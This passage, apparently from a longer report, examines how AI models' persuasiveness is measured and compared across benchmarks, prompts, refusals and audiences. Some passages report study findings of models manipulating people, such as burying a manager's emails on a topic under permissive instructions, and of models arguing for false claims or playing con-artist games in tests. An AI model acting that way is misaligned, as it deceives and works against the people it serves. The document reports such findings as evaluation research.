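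Singh and colleagues did not correct for timing because the number of days between two tweets had almost no correlation with the difference in their likes. The correlation was −0.006 overall and ranged from −0.054 to 0.003 across the different types of pair.

The correlation between the number of days separating two tweets and the difference in their likes can reveal a steady trend over time, but not variation from one tweet to the next. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't show that both tweets reached equal audiences. If a coin toss decided whether each tweet reached 1,000 or 10,000 people, the correlation would be near zero, yet in half of all pairs one tweet would have ten times the audience of the other.

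Tan and colleagues' check on identical tweets is stronger because it holds the wording fixed. It also gives a reason to doubt the 45-day window, because the two copies' retweet counts were much less closely related when pairs fell outside the limits on time gap and account size. PersuasionBench's researchers could have run a similar check, but they discarded pairs that differed by fewer than five characters. The Radeon pair was probably kept because its links differ.

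The 2025 version adds a better test of timing. Singh and colleagues predicted each tweet's likes from the hour and the day of the week. Timing explained 11% of the variation before filtering and 1.3% afterwards. They conclude that content quality is the primary driver of likes, but this doesn't follow, because the other 98.7% includes the effects of product launches, advertising, shares by famous users, luck and Twitter's ranking software as well as content.

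Twitter introduced ranked feeds after Tan and colleagues collected their tweets. In January 2015 the company began showing returning users a selection of tweets they had missed. It introduced a ranked timeline as an option in February 2016 and made it the default the following month. From late 2018, users could press a button to switch back to the newest tweets. Ranked feeds were therefore the default for about 85% of the period that PersuasionBench covers.

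A platform's ranking software can turn a small lead in likes into a large one. Suppose two equally good tweets each go to 1,000 followers first, and by chance one gets 10 likes and the other gets 14. The software then shows the first tweet to another 1,000 people and the second to another 5,000. If 1.2% of the new readers like either tweet, the final counts are 22 and 74. The second tweet has more than three times as many likes, although the wording made no difference.

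The software can also respond to the wording itself, for example by promoting a tweet that it expects people to click on. The extra likes are then a real effect of the wording, but they don't mean that it worked better on the people who read it. It helps to split the outcome in two:

log(likes) = log(views) + log(likes per view)

A company that wants attention cares about the total response, while a health department that texts everyone on its list cares only about the response per reader, because no software decides who gets the message. In this dataset, it is hard to separate how many people saw a tweet from how readers responded to it, because Twitter began to display view counts only in December 2022, a month before the collection ends.

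Unequal exposure affects models' scores through the judge's training. Ranking software consistently shows some kinds of posts to more people, so a judge trained on likes will learn to favor those kinds too. A model could then earn a high rating by writing what the software promotes instead of what persuades readers. Random differences in exposure would mostly add noise, which a judge can partly average out over a million pairs.

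### Likes and changes of belief

Even with equal audiences, likes might be a poor guide to persuasion. Many of the people who see a company's tweets already follow the company, so their likes may only show that they already approved of it. Several of the example tweets advertise contests, and people may like those mainly because they hope to win a prize, such as a monitor. Likes may still be some evidence of persuasion, because people tend to like messages they agree with, and a message has to get some attention before it can change anyone's mind.

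To explain why they call this persuasion rather than engagement, Singh and colleagues point to four other tasks. The models' ranking in the tournament agreed fairly well with their rankings on these tasks, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.69.

Three of the four tasks don't measure belief. In one, models predict how many people viewed a company's blog posts and how long they stayed. In another, models match tweets to the accounts that posted them. In the third, models predict whether users of a caption-writing tool voted for or against a caption. Users' options for explaining a positive vote included "Prompt accurately interpreted" and "Production ready", which describe satisfaction with a product.

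All four tasks also test how well a model predicts people's reactions or behaviour, so a model could do well without being able to write persuasively. General ability may explain much of the agreement, since stronger models tend to be better at both.

The fourth task is the only one with data on opinions. It uses an Anthropic experiment that measured people's views on a claim before and after they read an argument written by a person or a model. Singh and colleagues gave each model the argument and a participant's first rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, and asked it to predict the second rating. The rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.51 for GPT-4o, 0.47 for the trained model and 0.07 for Vicuna before training.

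The rise from 0.07 to 0.47, the paper's best evidence that learning from likes can teach a model something about opinions, has a simpler explanation. People who support a claim beforehand usually support it afterwards, so a model can do well by repeating the first rating. If first ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and views then change independently of the first rating with a standard deviation of 0.8, repeating the first rating gives a correlation of 0.88 with the later rating. The paper doesn't report how well this would have worked on the real data.

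Training may therefore have taught Vicuna to use the number in the prompt better without teaching it anything about arguments. The correlation between the predicted and actual *change* in rating would be more informative. GPT-4o also got the highest score without any training on these likes, so its result doesn't support a link between likes and persuasion.

### Persuasive-Pairs

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, asked people to compare texts directly instead of using engagement data. They took short texts written by people from news articles, clickbait posts, online arguments, conversations about charity and American presidential debates. GPT-4, Llama 3 or Mixtral rewrote each text to sound more or less persuasive, at a similar length.

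The resulting dataset, Persuasive-Pairs, contains 2,697 pairs of an original text and its rewrite. Three people judged each pair, choosing the text with more persuasive language and saying whether it had marginally, moderately or heavily more. They could not call a tie, even when their preference was slight.

The judges agreed fairly well. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.61. All the judges had degrees in the arts or humanities, and the researchers replaced sets of judgements that failed quality checks or agreed too little with the others, redoing 15.9% of the judgements in total. A more varied group of readers, without this filter, would probably agree less.

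Comparing pairs seems easier than grading texts one at a time. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) recorded only whether a model had attempted to persuade, because its automated evaluator of persuasive conversations could not reliably distinguish finer degrees of persuasion.

The human judgements alone could not rank the models, because each model had rewritten different texts and different people had judged them. Pauli and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to predict the average judgement on a scale from −3 to 3. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the human scores on pairs it had not trained on. Predictions based only on the difference in length had a correlation of 0.388, so the scorer had learned much more than a preference for longer texts. It also predicted scores well for rewrites by Mixtral when the researchers left that model out of the training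 data.

The researchers then used the scorer to compare five models' rewrites of the same 200 new texts. All five models could make the texts sound more persuasive, but only the smallest, Mistral 7B, differed significantly from the others, so the test was not sensitive enough to rank the other four on this task. It did distinguish them at making texts *less* persuasive, where Llama 3 was best.

### What people judge when they judge persuasiveness

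Pauli and colleagues say explicitly that they measure a style of writing, not whether it succeeds. This matters because readers can recognise an attempt to persuade and still resist it. Most judges would probably say that "Don't gamble with your life! Claim your FREE flu shot this Saturday before it's too late!" has more persuasive language than the original flu notice, but some residents would take it for a scam and stay at home.

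People may also be bad at predicting what persuades others. Singh and colleagues tried to test this with over a thousand advertisements by a large company. The marketers' budget for each advertisement correlated at only 0.04 to 0.21 with measures such as clicks and cost per purchase. But a company may spend more on an advertisement because the product is important, so a budget is not really a forecast. The experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which people often picked the wrong tweet, is better evidence, although it concerns retweets rather than persuasion.

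Asking people how a message affects them personally doesn't fully solve the problem. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that ratings of a message's effectiveness may overestimate its success, because people give socially acceptable answers or respond to a hypothetical situation. This error probably differs between models and could change their ranking, because a more emphatic style may raise a model's ratings more than its actual persuasiveness.

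A rewrite can also sound more persuasive because it makes a stronger claim. Pauli and colleagues did not check whether the models had invented content. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, two people checked 400 texts that models had written in a similar way. Of these, 97.7% passed the persuasion tests, but only 88.2% passed all the tests, which also covered factual content. Most failures were small changes to the facts.

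Judged persuasiveness is still useful when the concern is a text's style and there is no need to know how many minds it would change. A government office that uses a model to summarise a ballot measure wants a neutral summary, and a scorer of this kind could flag versions that sound like campaign material. It can also check whether a model follows an instruction to tone a text down.

In 2026, Dementaviciute and colleagues reused the Persuasive-Pairs scorer on fifteen models, including several far more advanced than those whose rewrites it was trained on. When they split the 230 base texts in half at random, the two halves gave almost identical rankings of the models, with a reliability of 0.99. Removing the effect of length changed the ranking very little. But the ranking had a correlation of only 0.54 with the average ranking from the other eight methods, slightly lower than its correlation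 of 0.58 with a measure of the models' general ability. A scorer that consistently gave higher scores to a certain style would also be this reliable, whether or not that style persuades anyone.

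## Comparing models under different prompts

When every model rewrites the same flu notice, the notice's own quality cancels out of the comparison, but the effect of the instruction may not. A model told to "keep every claim" can change only the phrasing, while one told to "make this as persuasive as you can" can also add new reasons, and two models can respond to that second instruction very differently. A tester can therefore measure each model's gain over the base text accurately and still not know which model is more persuasive.

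### A ranking that depends on the instruction

Suppose two models rewrite the flu notice under both instructions, and the health department sends each version to a random part of its mailing list. The table shows how many percentage points each version adds to attendance compared with the original.

| Instruction | Model A | Model B | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every claim | +3 | +2 | A by 1 |
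| Persuade freely | +4 | +7 | B by 3 |

Each of the four figures comes from a randomised comparison, yet the ranking reverses. The reason is easier to see if each gain is written as a sum:

gain = model + prompt + interaction

When both models get the same prompt, subtracting one gain from the other removes the prompt's general effect but not the interaction:

B's gain − A's gain = (model B − model A) + (B's interaction − A's interaction)

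The freer instruction raises model A's score by 1 point and model B's by 5, which turns A's 1-point lead into a 3-point lead for B. Testing on more residents would make each ranking more certain, but the two would still contradict each other. If A received the first prompt and B the second, the difference between their scores would also include the prompt's general effect.

The freer instruction also changes what the test measures. Perhaps model B's second version says that flu put sixty residents in hospital last winter, while model A added no facts under either instruction. An editor deletes B's new facts, and the shortened version gains 3 points instead of 7. Four of B's points then depended on added claims, and A leads on wording under both instructions, by 3 to 2 and by 4 to 3. (The split is approximate, because deleting a sentence also affects how the rest reads.)

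According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, larger models follow an instruction to sound more or less persuasive more faithfully than a small one does. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that prompts for different persuasive styles produce texts of very different lengths, and that limiting length can make the texts less persuasive. A word limit meant to make the comparison fair may therefore reduce one model's persuasiveness more than another's.

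### The same reversal in an experiment

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) measured a reversal of this kind with human participants. In November 2025, 6,157 people took part in an experiment on the US minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. Most talked to one of four models, which argued against their existing view, while a control group watched an unrelated video. One prompt just asked the model to persuade. The other was the information prompt, which Hackenburg and colleagues had found most effective in their 2025 experiments.

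The first two columns of figures show how much each model increased the share of people on its side, in percentage points compared with the control group. The third repeats the better of the two results, and the last gives the estimate for both prompts combined.

| Model | Plain | Information | Better prompt | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
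| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 15.9 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

GPT-5 ranks first with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt. GPT-5 and Claude are level if each model gets its better prompt, and Claude leads if the prompts are combined. Chen and colleagues describe the ranking of models as stable. It is broadly stable across the two issues when the prompts are combined, but it changes with the prompt used.

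The standard errors are between 2 and 5 points, so GPT-5's lead over Claude under the plain prompt could easily be due to chance. GPT-5's fall under the information prompt is better supported, because it appears for both issues and both directions of argument, although its size ranges from about 3 points to 22. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 12,988 people, found a similar fall for GPT-4.1, from 17.1 points to 12.7. Claude's improvement under the information prompt is less certain because it came entirely from the minimum wage issue, although on the full five-point opinion scale Claude improved on both issues.

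Both models followed the instruction. Another model rated their conversations on a scale from 1 to 5, and GPT-5's score for using named sources and numbers rose from 1.8 with the plain prompt to 4.8 with the information prompt, while Claude's rose from 2.3 to 4.6. But GPT-5 also became much less likely to ask about the participant's situation (from 4.0 to 2.8), while Claude changed little (from 3.8 to 3.5). GPT-5 also urged people to take action less often, and conversations with more of these appeals tended to have larger changes in attitude. That correlation doesn't prove that the appeals worked, because a model may suggest writing to a senator only once the other person has begun to agree. The ratings do show that the same instruction can change several behaviors at once, and that these changes can differ between models.

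Permission to manipulate can affect models just as unevenly. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) gave six models instructions that ranged from forbidding manipulation to explicitly allowing it. In one task, a model sorted a manager's email under pressure to bury messages on a certain topic. With the most permissive instructions, four of the models buried those messages more often than other mail, by more than 25 percentage points, while the Claude model's rate stayed at about zero. A test that used only the strictest instructions would have missed much of that difference. Instructions mattered far less in a debate task, the only one of the first five that scored a change in belief, where how much the jurors already disagreed had a much larger effect.

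### One prompt, the best prompt or an average

A tester has to decide which prompts count. There are three common policies, and each answers a different question.

Testing models with the same prompt shows which one does better with that exact instruction. The health department needs to know this if it has a fixed template and wants to choose a model to use with it. The result can mislead readers who take it as a general ranking, especially if the tester developed the prompt by trying it out on one of the models.

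Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can change how models rank. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers of an exact length and phrased the requirement in several ways. When "Answer using exactly eight words" became "Use no word count except eight", almost a quarter of the pairs among eleven models changed order, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth. *MemToC* (2026) found similar reversals in a test of how models handle conflicts between their own knowledge and the output of a software tool. A model's score varied by 7 to 15 points across three phrasings of the same prompt, as much as or more than most differences between models. Neither test measured persuasion, but prompts in persuasion tests often specify a length too. Because a program can count words exactly, a judge's taste can't explain the reversals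 that Zhan and colleagues found.

Testing each model with the best prompt found for it shows what the model can do for someone who works at getting the most out of it. This is the right test for a developer worried about a determined fraudster. However, the result depends on how hard the tester searched, and picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates it. If a model gains exactly 3 points with any prompt, and the test's random error has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten measured scores will average about 4.5, and the best of two about 3.6. A tester who tried ten prompts on one model and two on an equally good rival would, on average, measure a false lead of nearly a point for the first model.

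Researchers can compare models under different prompts by giving every model the same budget for prompt search, then testing each model's best prompt again on new texts and new readers. The result is only a lower limit on how persuasive each model can be, because a better prompt may exist. In a test of wording, the search also needs to be limited to prompts that keep the claims fixed. Otherwise, it will probably select whichever prompt leads the model to add the most convincing facts.

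*An average over sampled prompts* estimates how a model performs for a typical user, provided the prompts resemble what users write. In the invented example, models A and B average 3.5 and 4.5 points if the two instructions count equally, but A has the higher average if fewer than one user in four lets the model persuade freely. The average therefore depends on a judgement about how people use the models, and a researcher's own paraphrases are not a sample of what users write. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used three prompts, which began "Write an argument", "Craft a persuasive message" and "Generate a persuasive message". Using three makes the results less dependent on any one phrasing, but all three asked for essentially the same thing.

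An average over so few prompts is also less certain than it looks. Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026), in *AfriSyCo*, studied models as the targets of persuasion. After a model had answered a question correctly, the researchers either suggested a wrong answer as a possibility or stated that it was correct. Stating that it was correct made models 30.4 points more likely to choose it, averaged over three phrasings that gave 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 points. The 95% confidence interval is 28.4 to 32.3 if only those three phrasings are of interest, but 20.7 to 42.0 if it also accounts for the choice of phrasings. Awuni and colleagues regard even the wider interval as a rough check because they used only three phrasings.

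The same arithmetic applies when comparing two models. If the gap between them varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 2 points, an average over three prompts has a standard error of about 1.2 points, no matter how many people read the texts. Using sixteen prompts would reduce the standard error to 0.5 points.

Zhan and colleagues recommend reporting the average score, the score with the least favourable phrasing, and the gap between the best and worst phrasings. For persuasion risk, the least favourable phrasing is the one that produces the highest score. A table of every model's score under every prompt is better still, because readers can then compare the models in whichever way suits their question.

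### Nine tests of the same fifteen models

Published tests differ not only in how their prompts are phrased but also in the task, the length of the exchange and the scoring. The October 2026 comparison by Dementaviciute and colleagues is the best evidence on how much these differences matter, because it ran nine tests on the same fifteen models.

Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. One test, a debate in which the model defends a wrong answer, gave unstable scores, partly because the researchers had capped message length. Most of the analysis therefore uses the other eight tests, whose model rankings had an average correlation of 0.25. The highest correlation between any two tests was 0.73.

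Noise within the eight tests does not explain why they disagree. When the researchers split each test's items in half, the two halves ranked the models in much the same order, and correcting for the remaining noise raised the average correlation between tests only to 0.29. The choice of models matters more. The 95% interval that accounts for it runs from 0 to 0.50, so a different set of fifteen models might have produced moderate agreement or none.

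The limited agreement between tests came mainly from the weaker models, because most tests put the smallest ones near the bottom. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own computers, and 0.00 among the five they reached through developers' APIs, which were the most advanced. This is weak evidence that the tests would never agree about leading models, because five is a small number to rank and models of similar strength are harder to separate. But regulators care most about leading models, and their ranking may depend largely on the choice of test.

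The tests fall roughly into two groups. Five involve open persuasion, such as defending an opinion or rewriting a text, and their rankings had an average correlation of 0.56. The three that require manipulation had almost no correlation with each other (0.03) or with the rest (0.06). Claude Fable 5.1 was in the top two on four of the five open tests and in the bottom two on all three manipulative ones. The researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping only eight tests, so the pattern could be chance, and it was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of groupings. It does fit the results of Zaman and colleagues, whose rankings of six models by how often they manipulated had an average correlation of only 0.055 across five tasks.

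### General ability and completing the task

General ability explains part of the agreement between persuasion tests. Dementaviciute and colleagues gave each model a capability score, the average of a knowledge test and a test of following instructions. The correlation between this score and the persuasion rankings ranged from 0.90, for a test of changing a listener's opinion, to −0.57, for a test of arguing for false claims. When they removed the part of each ranking that capability predicted, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.25 to 0.15. Two persuasion tests can therefore agree mostly because generally stronger models score higher on both.

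The single-message study by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests how ability might raise scores. In 2024, 25,982 American adults gave their opinion on one of ten political issues, most of them after reading a message of about 200 words. The study used 720 messages from 24 models, the smallest of which had 70 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each doubling in model size increased persuasion by about 0.9 percentage points.

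The researchers then scored each message on task completion, giving one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the right side. Models that averaged 2 points or fewer were not persuasive. After the researchers adjusted for this score, the advantage of larger models shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. Length, readability, and moral and emotional language did not significantly predict which models were more persuasive.

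The larger models' advantage may come mostly from writing coherent messages on the right subject rather than from greater skill at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues are cautious about this reading because task completion was not randomly assigned and may accompany some other skill that they did not measure. Even if task completion explains the advantage, it still matters in practice, because a campaign that needs usable messages does better with a model that reliably writes them.

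The two leading models of that time, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, had perfect scores, so basic coherence can't explain differences between today's best models. But it may explain why Dementaviciute and colleagues found the most agreement at the bottom of the range, since a model that loses track of the task will do badly on nearly any test.

### Willingness and ability

A strong model can also fail a task by refusing it. When Dementaviciute and colleagues left out refusals and empty answers instead of counting them as zero, the average correlation between tests rose from 0.25 to 0.34. Most of that rise came from Claude Fable 5.1's refusal to play any round of a game in which it had to trick the listener into saying a secret word. Nearly all the rest came from the con-artist game, which Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused almost every time.

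Those figures include only open refusals. In the false-claim test, the researchers also looked for indirect refusals, where a model appears to do the task but corrects the falsehood. Each model had to write 1,320 paragraphs, one for every combination of 120 questions and eleven persuasion strategies. The listener then answered the question after each paragraph, and the model scored if the listener gave the false answer.

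Models declined, openly or indirectly, in anywhere from 12% of paragraphs (LG's EXAONE 4.0.1) to 84% (Claude Fable 5.1). Models that declined more often scored lower, with a correlation of −0.81. More capable models also declined more often, which is why this test ranked them low.

If declined attempts persuade nobody, the score is a product:

score = share of attempts argued × success rate when arguing

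GPT-5.6 Sol argued in roughly 36% of its paragraphs and succeeded in about 91% of those, which gives a score of about 33%. A model that argued in 88% of its paragraphs with the median success rate of 63% would score about 55%, so it would rank higher despite being much less convincing when it argues.

Scoring only the paragraphs that supported the false claim changed the ranking considerably. The models that declined most often now appeared the most persuasive, and the test's average correlation with the other tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. Dementaviciute and colleagues conclude that persuasion scores reflect both ability and willingness, and that a low score on a manipulative task may reflect stronger safeguards rather than weaker ability.

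### Why compliant attempts are not a fair sample

The compliant-only score is also flawed, because each model's refusals determine which items count. For example, two equally skilled models might be asked to argue for 100 false claims, of which 50 are plausible and 50 are absurd. Either model can convince the listener of the plausible claims 90% of the time and the absurd ones 30% of the time. Model A argues for all 100 and succeeds 60% of the time. Model B argues for only 45 of the plausible claims and 5 of the absurd ones, and succeeds in 84% of those attempts. Counting B's refusals as zero would lower its score to 42%. Neither score matches B's true ability, which is the same as A's.

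Refusals can also make a model look less persuasive than it is. If a model declines to argue for the most believable falsehoods, perhaps because they could do the most harm, it would be tested only on the less believable ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 91% could therefore reflect great skill, an easier set of claims, or both. The better agreement with other tests makes skill more plausible but not certain, because the more capable models also declined more often, which left smaller and more heavily selected sets of paragraphs.

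A fairer comparison uses only the items that both models attempted, matched by question and strategy. This works for two models that rarely decline. With fifteen models, it may leave very few items, since Claude Fable 5.1 alone would reduce the 1,320 paragraphs to about 210, and those may be unusual. A developer can instead test a version of the model from before its final safety training, but outsiders rarely have access to one.

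A tester can show how much the declined attempts could matter by calculating the success rate under two extreme assumptions. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate over the whole set would be 33% if it had failed in every paragraph where it declined, and about 97% if it had succeeded in all of them. Only more data or further assumptions can narrow that range.

Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend stating what the model was asked to do and reporting refusals, including indirect ones, separately from persuasive success. A report could give the share of attempts that each model declined, its score with refusals counted as zero, and its success rate when it argued, along with the number of items used to calculate that rate and the range just described. It should give these figures separately for each prompt, because changing the instruction can affect a model's willingness to argue as well as its ability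 to persuade.

Which figure matters most depends on who controls the model. If people can use it only through the developer's service, the score with refusals counted as zero is a reasonable guide to what an ordinary user will get. That score is a poor guide to the risk from gpt-oss-120b, because anyone can download the model and train it to stop refusing.

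## Comparing models on different audiences

Two models' scores may not be comparable if different people read their texts, even when the models follow the same prompts. A matched pair from one Twitter account avoids this problem because both tweets go to the same followers, but the result then describes only that audience. If one of ABC's two tweets about Thanksgiving hours had the better wording, it was better for ABC's followers, and members of a shop workers' union might have preferred the other.

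Subtraction doesn't remove an interaction between wording and audience, and an average over thousands of accounts still describes only the mix of followers those accounts happen to have.

### When the account and the audience change together

In one PersuasionBench task, a model receives a tweet from one account and writes a version that should do well for another account with a different audience. Singh and colleagues reason that Twitter has no audience targeting, so the account that posts a tweet determines who sees it. They therefore looked for companies with several regional accounts, such as Samsung's accounts for India, Kenya and Canada. They grouped accounts whose tweets shared many keywords, links, hashtags and mentions, then used GPT-4 to find further matches and to select accounts aimed at different countries. This produced the benchmark's 135,000 cross-audience pairs.

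These pairs can't isolate the effect of the audience, because the account posting the tweet changes too. Suppose a Samsung tweet does well in India and a reworded version does even better in Kenya, relative to what each account usually gets. Kenyans may have liked the new wording, they may trust their local account more, or the phone may have gone on sale there that week. If both accounts posted both versions, a researcher could see whether the two audiences prefer different wordings. Separating the account's effect from the audience's would require another test, such as showing Kenyan readers the same tweet under the Indian account's name.

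The ranking of models changes on this task. The specially trained model leads when all the tasks are combined, but here its rating is 1134 and GPT-4o's is 1241, which implies that GPT-4o would win 65% of their contests. This is surprising, because the judge was trained on the same tweets as the specially trained model and probably favours it. But adapting a tweet for another account is a different task from improving it for the same one, so the change in ranking may have nothing to do with how the two audiences respond.

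Singh and colleagues also tested whether models could tell which account had posted a tweet. With five examples, GPT-4o was right 95% of the time when the options were random accounts. It was right 59% of the time when the accounts all belonged to one brand but served different audiences, compared with 10% for guessing. Regional tweets evidently contain clues about their audience. But a place name may be enough to identify an account, and a writer can learn little from it about what persuades people there.

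### When the listener stays the same and the speaker changes

ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit, provides pairs in which the listener is fixed instead. Users post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to change it. When a reply succeeds, the poster answers with a delta symbol and explains what changed. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) paired replies that had won a delta with replies to the same post that had not. This produced 4,263 pairs, with replies matched on the words they share, according to *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026).

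The outcome is an identifiable person reporting a change of mind, which is much closer to persuasion than a like is. But the two replies usually come from different users, so the displayed source varies, and the claims vary too. In one pair, the original poster wants drivers to choose their own speed. One reply is about how courts would decide who had caused an accident, and the other is about fast cars coming up behind slow ones.

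Even the listener isn't quite the same for both replies. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Early replies also did better among people taking part for the first time, so the advantage doesn't come only from experienced debaters arriving first. By the tenth reply, the poster may have read nine others and already changed their mind. Having every model argue with the same person therefore isn't enough to make a comparison fair, since each argument can change that person's views before the next one.

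Fixing the listener lets researchers study how well a text suits its reader. Tan, Niculae and colleagues trained one program on the words in the replies and another on how each reply's language related to the original post. On new data, the first picked the winning reply 59.6% of the time and the second 65.1%. The most useful single clue was that winning replies used different words from the post. The researchers don't claim that this difference caused the replies to win. One possible explanation is that replies with different words often give a reason the poster hadn't considered. Labruna and colleagues had five language models, none of them current, score each reply without seeing the post. The models gave the winning reply the higher score only 54% to 57% of the time.

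### How the better model can get the lower score

Suppose researchers compare two models, X and Y, by how many points their texts move readers' opinions. Undecided readers move more than committed ones, and Y's texts move both groups 1 point more than X's do. The researchers test X mostly on undecided readers and Y mostly on committed ones.

| Model | Effect on undecided readers | Effect on committed readers | Undecided share of its test | Overall score |
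|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 1 | 80% | 5.0 |
| Y | 7 | 2 | 20% | 3.0 |

X's score is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.0, and Y's is 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.0. X scores 2 points higher, although Y is 1 point better with both undecided and committed readers. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. X's test had 60 percentage points more undecided readers, who move 5 points further than committed ones, so its audience gave it a 3-point advantage, which is larger than Y's 1-point lead within each group.

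The remedy is to reweight both tests to the same target audience. Each reader gets a weight:

weight = group's share of the target audience / group's share of the test

If half the target audience is undecided, each undecided reader in X's test gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and each committed reader gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. In Y's test, each undecided reader gets 2.5 and each committed reader gets 0.625. The scores become 3.5 for X and 4.5 for Y.

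Y would lead by 1 point with any target audience, because its lead is the same in both groups. If Y instead led by 3 points among undecided readers and trailed by 1 among committed ones, it would lead overall only in audiences that were more than a quarter undecided. In that case, a tester has to say which audience the ranking is for.

Reweighting requires the tester to ask readers whether they are undecided before they read anything, since a persuasive text can change the answer. Often it isn't clear what to ask. Tan, Niculae and colleagues tried to predict from a ChangeMyView post whether anyone would change the poster's mind. Their program scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and people who tried a similar task in a pilot did no better than guessing.

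Both tests must also include enough readers from every group in the target audience. If X's test had no committed readers, reweighting could not estimate how they would have responded. If it had only a few, the reweighted estimate would be noisy. For example, if 80% of 1,000 readers are undecided and the rest are committed, reweighting to an even split gives an estimate as precise as one from 640 readers chosen in the right proportions. If 98% are undecided, the equivalent sample is only about 78 readers.

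Finally, the comparison is valid only if the two tests don't differ in anything unmeasured that affects how readers respond. Suppose X and Y are equally persuasive, but people who rarely follow politics are easier to persuade than people who follow it closely. If X's undecided readers rarely follow politics and Y's follow it closely, X will look more persuasive even among undecided readers, and weighting by how many readers are undecided can't correct that.

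When models are tested on different audiences, it can help to have them rewrite the same text and to measure each rewrite's gain over the original. Suppose the original moves undecided readers by 5 points and committed readers by 0, while model X's rewrite moves them by 6 and 1, and model Y's by 7 and 2. X's gain is 1 point in both groups and Y's is 2, so the models can be compared even if their tests had different mixes of these readers. This works only if the gain from a rewrite is about the same for every group.

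### When a platform chooses the readers

Advertising platforms such as Meta have A/B tests that randomly split users between two ads. Not everyone assigned to an ad sees it, however, so the two groups of readers can still differ. The platform runs an automatic auction for each chance to show an ad, and the result depends partly on its prediction of how that user will respond. Each ad therefore tends to reach the people who seem most likely to respond to it, which researchers call *divergent delivery*.

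Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, found that different ads reached different mixes of men and women in a recruitment campaign they ran with the City of Detroit in 2018. The campaign tested 14 ads on Facebook and Instagram users aged 18 to 40 who lived near the city. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads for domestic violence officers, but 47.4% of those who saw ads for patrol officers. The pictures probably explain part of that gap, since one set showed mostly women and the other had a man in the foreground. The text seems to have mattered too, since women made up 50.3% of the people who saw emotional versions and 49.2% of those who saw rational versions, which differed only in their copy. These gaps are small, but gender is one of the few traits the platform reports to advertisers, so differences in other traits could go unnoticed.

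Braun and Schwartz also show how the platform can create the same reversal as in the table. They imagine an ad based on words and an ad based on numbers, shown to users they call Poets and Quants. The words ad scores higher with both Poets (12 points against 8) and Quants (31 against 29). But if Quants are 42% of the people who see the words ad and 74% of those who see the numbers ad, the words ad scores 20 overall and the numbers ad scores 24.

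An experimenter can't properly reweight these results because the platform doesn't disclose most of the traits it uses to choose readers. Adding a control group for each ad lets the experimenter measure that ad's effect on its own readers, but the two sets of readers still differ.

The best evidence on how common divergent delivery is comes from Meta's data. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) compares the people who saw each ad on up to 86 traits, including 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarise a user's behaviour. Across 181,890 A/B tests, 22% of the differences between audiences were larger than 0.2 standard deviations. In some of these tests, advertisers had deliberately chosen different target audiences or budgets, so Meta's software didn't cause all of the imbalance. When both ads had the same goal,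 target audience, budget and bids, the share was 14.4% for ads aimed at sales or similar actions and 5.1% for ads aimed at raising awareness.

Stricter settings reduced the problem further. The researchers found only three awareness tests that used a single still image per ad and showed it about once per person. In those tests, no difference between audiences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. In 17 older tests with the same settings, about 3% of the differences in the 72 behavioural numbers exceeded that size. The researchers, four of whom work for Meta (one part-time) and one of whom does not, don't claim to have eliminated divergent delivery. They advise outside experimenters to check that the audiences match in age and gender, but warn that matched audiences may still differ in hidden traits.

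As a further precaution, *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field experiment on social media comments, used an ad budget large enough to reach nearly everyone in the target area. If almost every eligible user sees the assigned ad, the software has little effect on who sees it.

Whether divergent delivery is a flaw depends on what the test is meant to measure. A company deciding which model should write its Facebook ads may want the combined effect of the text and the platform's choice of readers, because the platform will also choose who sees the ads it runs after the test. A researcher who wants to know which model writes more persuasively has to separate the effect of the text from the effect of who saw it.

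### Reweighting texts instead of readers

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *TEXT-TRANSPORT*, address a related problem, where the texts in an experiment differ from the texts a researcher cares about. Their method, Text-Transport, starts with an experiment that randomly assigned texts to readers. It gives more weight to responses to texts that resemble the target collection:

weight = probability of the text in the target collection / probability of the text in the experiment

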